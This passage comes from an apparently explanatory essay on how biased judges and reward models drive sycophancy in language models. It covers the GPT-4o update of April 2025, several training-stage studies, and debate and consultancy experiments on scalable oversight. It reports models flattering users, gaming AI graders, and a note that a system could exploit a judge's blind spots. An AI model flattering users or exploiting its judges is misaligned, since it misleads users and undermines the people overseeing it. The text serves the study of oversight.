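To see whether such gaps occur in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from several benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts contained a user's wrong guess. In others, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers by instructing a model to take each side. They scored the answers with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

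The three reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then applied best-of-N to a Llama 3 model. As N grew, the model became more sycophantic on prompts where the average score favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This matches the prediction, although the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. A version of the Llama model with preference training was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, but this compares only one pair of models.

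The gap may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user probably writes in a warmer tone, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. They also measured reward model scores, not the bias of the human raters, so the experiment gives no value for b(a) or B.

### Judged and true regret as β grows

The chatbot from the earlier sections shows what happens to regret. Its correct answer is worth 0.60 and its flattering answer 0.50, but the judge scores them 0.60 and 0.65. Suppose the starting model also gives careless answers, which are worth 0.10 and get accurate scores. If half its answers are careless, 35% correct and 15% flattering, the tilted policy gives these results:

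| β | Careless | Correct | Flattering | Judged regret per answer | True regret per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.293 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 7% | 60% | 33% | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 58% | 41% | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0% | 46% | 54% | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.001 | 0.098 |

Judged regret falls all the way down the table, but true regret falls only until β is about 10, then rises towards the bias floor of 0.10.

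A lemma from Shapira and colleagues explains both columns. As β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with judged reward under the current policy. Judged reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so judged regret can't rise. For true reward, the covariance is positive while training mainly removes careless answers, but turns negative once training mainly replaces correct answers with flattering ones.

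The best stopping point is therefore somewhere in the middle, but the judge's scores can't be used to locate it because they keep improving past it. To find it, the developer needs accurate measurements of true quality on at least a sample of answers.

Optimisation strength, β, is separate from the number of rounds, T. At a fixed β of 10, the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps judged regret at 0.032 per answer however long training lasts. A no-regret learner corresponds to letting β grow without limit. The penalty prevents this chatbot from reaching the bias floor, but only by stopping it from fully optimising the judge's scores.

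### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they pick the one closest to what ordinary preference training would produce. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief:

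λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the starting model's average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is its average over corrective ones. In the example with a reward advantage of 0.2, the penalty is exactly 0.2, and agreement stays at 30% for every β. In the example with a few very high-scoring agreeing answers, the penalty is zero at β = 2 and 0.54 at β = 10. The developer would have to recalculate the penalty whenever the optimisation strength changed.

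The penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level but doesn't reduce it. It also requires the developer to know in advance which prompts contain a false belief and which answers agree with it. Penalizing agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to contradict users who are right. The developer can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but may share a user's mistake about a business plan.

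Like Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm, the agreement penalty needs a label for each answer, and in practice another model would have to supply it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such detector will make mistakes, especially when a user only implies a belief, and that training may exploit its systematic errors. The bias would then come from the detector instead of the rater. They haven't tested their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

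### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Friday, 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

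OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's data and its memory of past conversations. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

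OpenAI published no figures, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favours a correction by 0.10 and the thumbs ratings favour agreement by 0.30. If the ratings carry 10% of the weight, the combined reward still favours the correction by 0.06. At 30% of the weight, it favours agreement by 0.02, and strong optimisation would then push the model towards agreement. The ratings also came from the people who wrote the prompts, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most bias.

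Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the pre-release evaluations measured. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

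The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just been trained on. A model that had learned to please those raters would do well. User feedback still had some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. In its shorter account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help only when users eventually see how the advice worked out.

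The incident is good evidence that a popular feedback signal can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used model. It can't show how large the raters' bias was or how much of the change that bias caused, because several parts of the training changed together. It also wasn't an online-learning experiment, since nobody chose a comparison policy or measured regret against it.

### Sycophancy before preference training

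Other evidence suggests that models are often sycophantic before any rater compares their answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, comes before preference training. On three benchmarks, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

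Preference training could have opposite effects on different measures of sycophancy, even within one model. It reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave up correct answers under pressure from 51% to 45%, but raised its agreement with users' opinions from 85% to 92%. These mixed results are compatible with the covariance theorem, which predicts an increase only where the reward favours agreement, but they count against the common view that preference raters are the main source of sycophancy. Two of the benchmarks measure agreement with opinions and emotional or social validation, though, which don't necessarily involve a false belief.

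*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Models that have only learned to predict text already lean towards a claim in the prompt, and lean further if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When a user objects to an answer without giving a reason, these models mostly keep their answer. Every model that was trained further gave up correct answers more often than the model it started from. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

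*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) instead reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at the preference stage. But it comes from another model and passes to the student through preference data that look neutral. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples had only a weak effect. If sycophancy can spread this way, checking comparisons for a visible preference for agreement could miss much of the problem.

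Rater bias might also enter before the preference stage. OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples come from people or existing models. If those models learned from biased ratings, their answers could carry the bias into the next model's fine-tuning. Comparing one model's scores at different stages can't show how much of its sycophancy came from earlier models.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Sycophancy persists, though models differ widely. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a GPT model changed 21–23% of its initially correct answers under pressure, averaged over languages, while a Llama model changed 47–73%, depending on the language and the test. Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses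 of language models and found that almost half had disappeared, typically 16 months after someone first described them. Губайловский writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the work, that sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had become worse.

Users still reward sycophancy. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in *Science* from March 2026 that compared 11 models with human advisers. The human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases, and by Lee's reading the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on these users' ratings would reward the behaviour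 that misled them.

Replacing human raters with AI graders removes the bias caused by the user's wish for approval but can introduce others. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

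Measurements of sycophancy also have problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's sycophancy score changes substantially when the user phrases a view as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites the concern that the score usually comes from an automated judge, which researchers have typically not checked against people's own perception of sycophancy.

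## Experiments that measure how often judges are systematically wrong

A bound that contains δ, ε′ or B is useful only if someone can estimate that quantity. How often raters agree with each other is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be badly misleading.

Suppose two raters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 82 questions. If they share a misconception and miss the same 10, they agree on all 100 and look more reliable, even though adding more raters doesn't average out shared errors.

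Disagreement between raters is more informative because it sets a lower limit on their error rate. When two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so raters who disagree on 18% of questions have an average error rate of at least 9%. However, a safety argument requires an upper limit on error, which the disagreement rate doesn't provide.

### Measuring error without an answer key

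Setting an upper limit on how often judges are systematically wrong requires questions with known answers, which are scarcest where oversight matters most. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may propose alignment solutions whose arguments people can't evaluate, in which case nobody could tell whether the judge's verdict was right. Wei Dai made this point by asking Irving how an experiment could ever verify δ.

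Both of Irving's answers are incomplete. Comparing ordinary judges with a larger expert team measures only how often the two differ. If the judges are wrong on 10% of questions and the team shares 40% of those mistakes, the measured error rate is 6%.

Irving's fallback is to set δ by what keeps the system useful. This shows how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, which may have little to do with how much error the judges make. If the system stops being useful at a tolerance of 3% and the judges are wrong 8% of the time, the developer will choose a setting that is useful but unsafe. Whoever judges whether the system is still making progress may also share the judges' bias.

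Experimenters get around the lack of known correct answers by choosing judges who know less than some other group. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't, with the specialists' answers serving as the key. In its trial experiment, people who could talk to an unreliable language model did better than the model alone and better than people without it.

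### People checking a model's answers

Checking may contribute little to that result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, 4.5 on average against 5.6. Those who sent no messages did best. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, will score 80% without catching an error. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

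Harder questions might also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy. The pattern didn't appear in a reading task where participants had too little time to read the story and so could rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

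The design also shows whether participants' errors tended to follow the model's. Each participant had exactly one question that the model had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. These two figures would be similar if people's errors were unrelated to the model's. Some of the difference may come from questions that are hard for everyone, but participants had been close to guessing before they consulted the model. The 72 correct answers also overstate participants' skill at catching the model's errors, since in 20 of them the model gave arguments for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from the model's replies.

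Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This produced no significant overall gain, although in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong.

In the main experiment, which gave people much more opportunity to check, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

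In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer raised people's trust in its conclusion.

The spread of the scores also suggests shared errors. Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, the standard deviation was 4 percentage points. If each person had an independent 74% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The spread would be narrower if people mostly missed the same questions. Ten others who worked without any AI help also averaged 73%, but their standard deviation was 12 points, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people provide only weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier point about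 agreement, since the AI's answer seems to have made judges more alike without making them more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggested lookups were likely to help.

### Debates about ten discoveries

Debate did better in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments that many people haven't heard of or don't believe in, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets, mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. For each development they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the American government in the 1970s either banned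 supersonic passenger flight or funded exploratory research into it and gave up.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three short rounds. Before reading the debate, each person said whether they believed the development existed and which statement was true. About half were initially wrong about whether it existed. The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions, including group discussions and a "consultancy" condition in which one AI argued for an assigned answer and the judge questioned it.

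Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched to the wrong one. Part of the rise could be noise, since random answers would also move accuracy from 41% towards 50%, but they would have reversed about half of the verdicts in each group. Consultancy left accuracy at about 50%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

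Debate reduced the systematic error but didn't remove it. After the debate, people with the wrong general belief chose the false statement 56% of the time, compared with 30% for people with the right belief. The gap between the two groups fell from 42 percentage points before the debate to 26 after it. The remaining errors could be random or come from biases that both groups share, and the data can't separate these.

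AI judges reacted to the debates in opposite ways:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but the other changes were. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Using seven copies of Claude instead of three did not reliably help. An error rate measured on one judge therefore can't be carried over to another, which matters for plans like the debate safety case, where a model stands in for human judges.

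This study, too, has a problem with its answer key, because no specialists checked the statements. One general statement it counts as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. The study puts anyone who doubts this in the group with the wrong belief, and that classification is at least debatable.

### Judges as a source of reward labels

In training, a judge usually has to accept or reject a stronger system's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges at this task on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, where tests or hidden solutions determine which answers are correct. In the consultancy condition, the stronger model defended its answer. The debate condition added a critic that examined the answer and could agree with it.

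Hearing only a defence of an answer made judges more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. This systematic error is dangerous because training on wrongly accepted answers tends to do more damage than training on wrongly rejected ones. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct answers that it rejected. Adding a second defender instead of a critic did not have this effect on the programming problems.

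In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often stopped checking for itself. With gpt-oss models, reviewers found that the judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Critics' mistakes were also mostly failures to object, so a judge that relies on a critic can end up with the same bias.

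Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure whether the critic outperforms the judge before they use debate to label rewards. This measurement is practical for code and puzzles, but for a research proposal it would again require an answer key.

### Could these rates stand in for δ or B?

The preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 gives enough detail to estimate the judges' bias. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judged reward is the share of participants who accepted the answer, then correct answers score 0.82 and wrong ones 0.62. The average bias is therefore −0.18 on correct answers and +0.62 on wrong ones. With B = 0.62, the 2BT term allows a loss of 1.24 per decision, but no decision can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless here.

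The true B could be larger still, because B is the greatest bias on any answer and these figures are averages. Correct answers outscore wrong ones by 0.20 on average, and a learner would prefer them if every question had this gap. But questions on which most judges prefer the wrong answer would still leave a bias floor, and the averages don't show how many of these there are.

Using the overall error rate of 29% as δ has a different problem, which is that the rate depends on how often the model is wrong. The model was wrong on a quarter of these questions. With the same acceptance rates, the judges' error rate would be 40% if the model were wrong half the time and 20% if it were wrong one time in twenty. The acceptance rates would probably change too, as people learned how far to trust the model.

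Training also changes which questions reach the judge, and none of these experiments trained a system against its judges. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters statements to defend, so their results describe average cases, not the claims a system would choose in order to win. The measured rates are therefore estimates for systems that haven't been trained against their judges, and could be far too low after such training.

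Developers would get a better estimate by having the judge assess trained systems' work on questions with known answers, and repeating the test after each round of retraining. This could still miss rare blind spots. If a judge makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 1%. But a blind spot that covers one question in a thousand has a 74% chance of being absent from that sample, and a system that discovered the blind spot could exploit it constantly.

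### What researchers still want to know about human error

In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to combine the judgements of people who know less than the model they are rating, so that training still produces good outputs. The institute assumes that someone could in theory establish how good any given output is.

One proposal is to give more weight to confident raters. In the study by Carro and colleagues, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, though it meant discarding 72% of the verdicts. But consultancy and online research both made people more confident without making them better at catching the AI's errors, so the weighting could backfire after one-sided persuasion.

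The agenda also includes pooling raters and letting them talk to each other. Carro and colleagues took majority votes over individual verdicts grouped into panels of three. After the debate, panels in which most people had started with the right general belief were correct 83% of the time, compared with 42% when most had started with the wrong one. Letting raters talk after the debate left accuracy at about 62%. A developer choosing raters would need to know in advance which beliefs they share and whether those beliefs are wrong.

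Other questions concern how raters work. More time per judgement might improve accuracy, but it leaves fewer judgements to train on. Raters with AI assistants may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Non-experts can sometimes tell from an expert's tone whether to trust what they hear, and UK AISI asks whether AI systems give comparable signals, perhaps detectable only with tools that inspect the systems' internal workings.

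The agenda raises the problem of attention in auditing AI agents. Nearly everything an auditor sees may be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. Judges in the experiments above saw wrong answers far more often, so an auditor who does well in such a test may miss a much larger share of the failures in real use.
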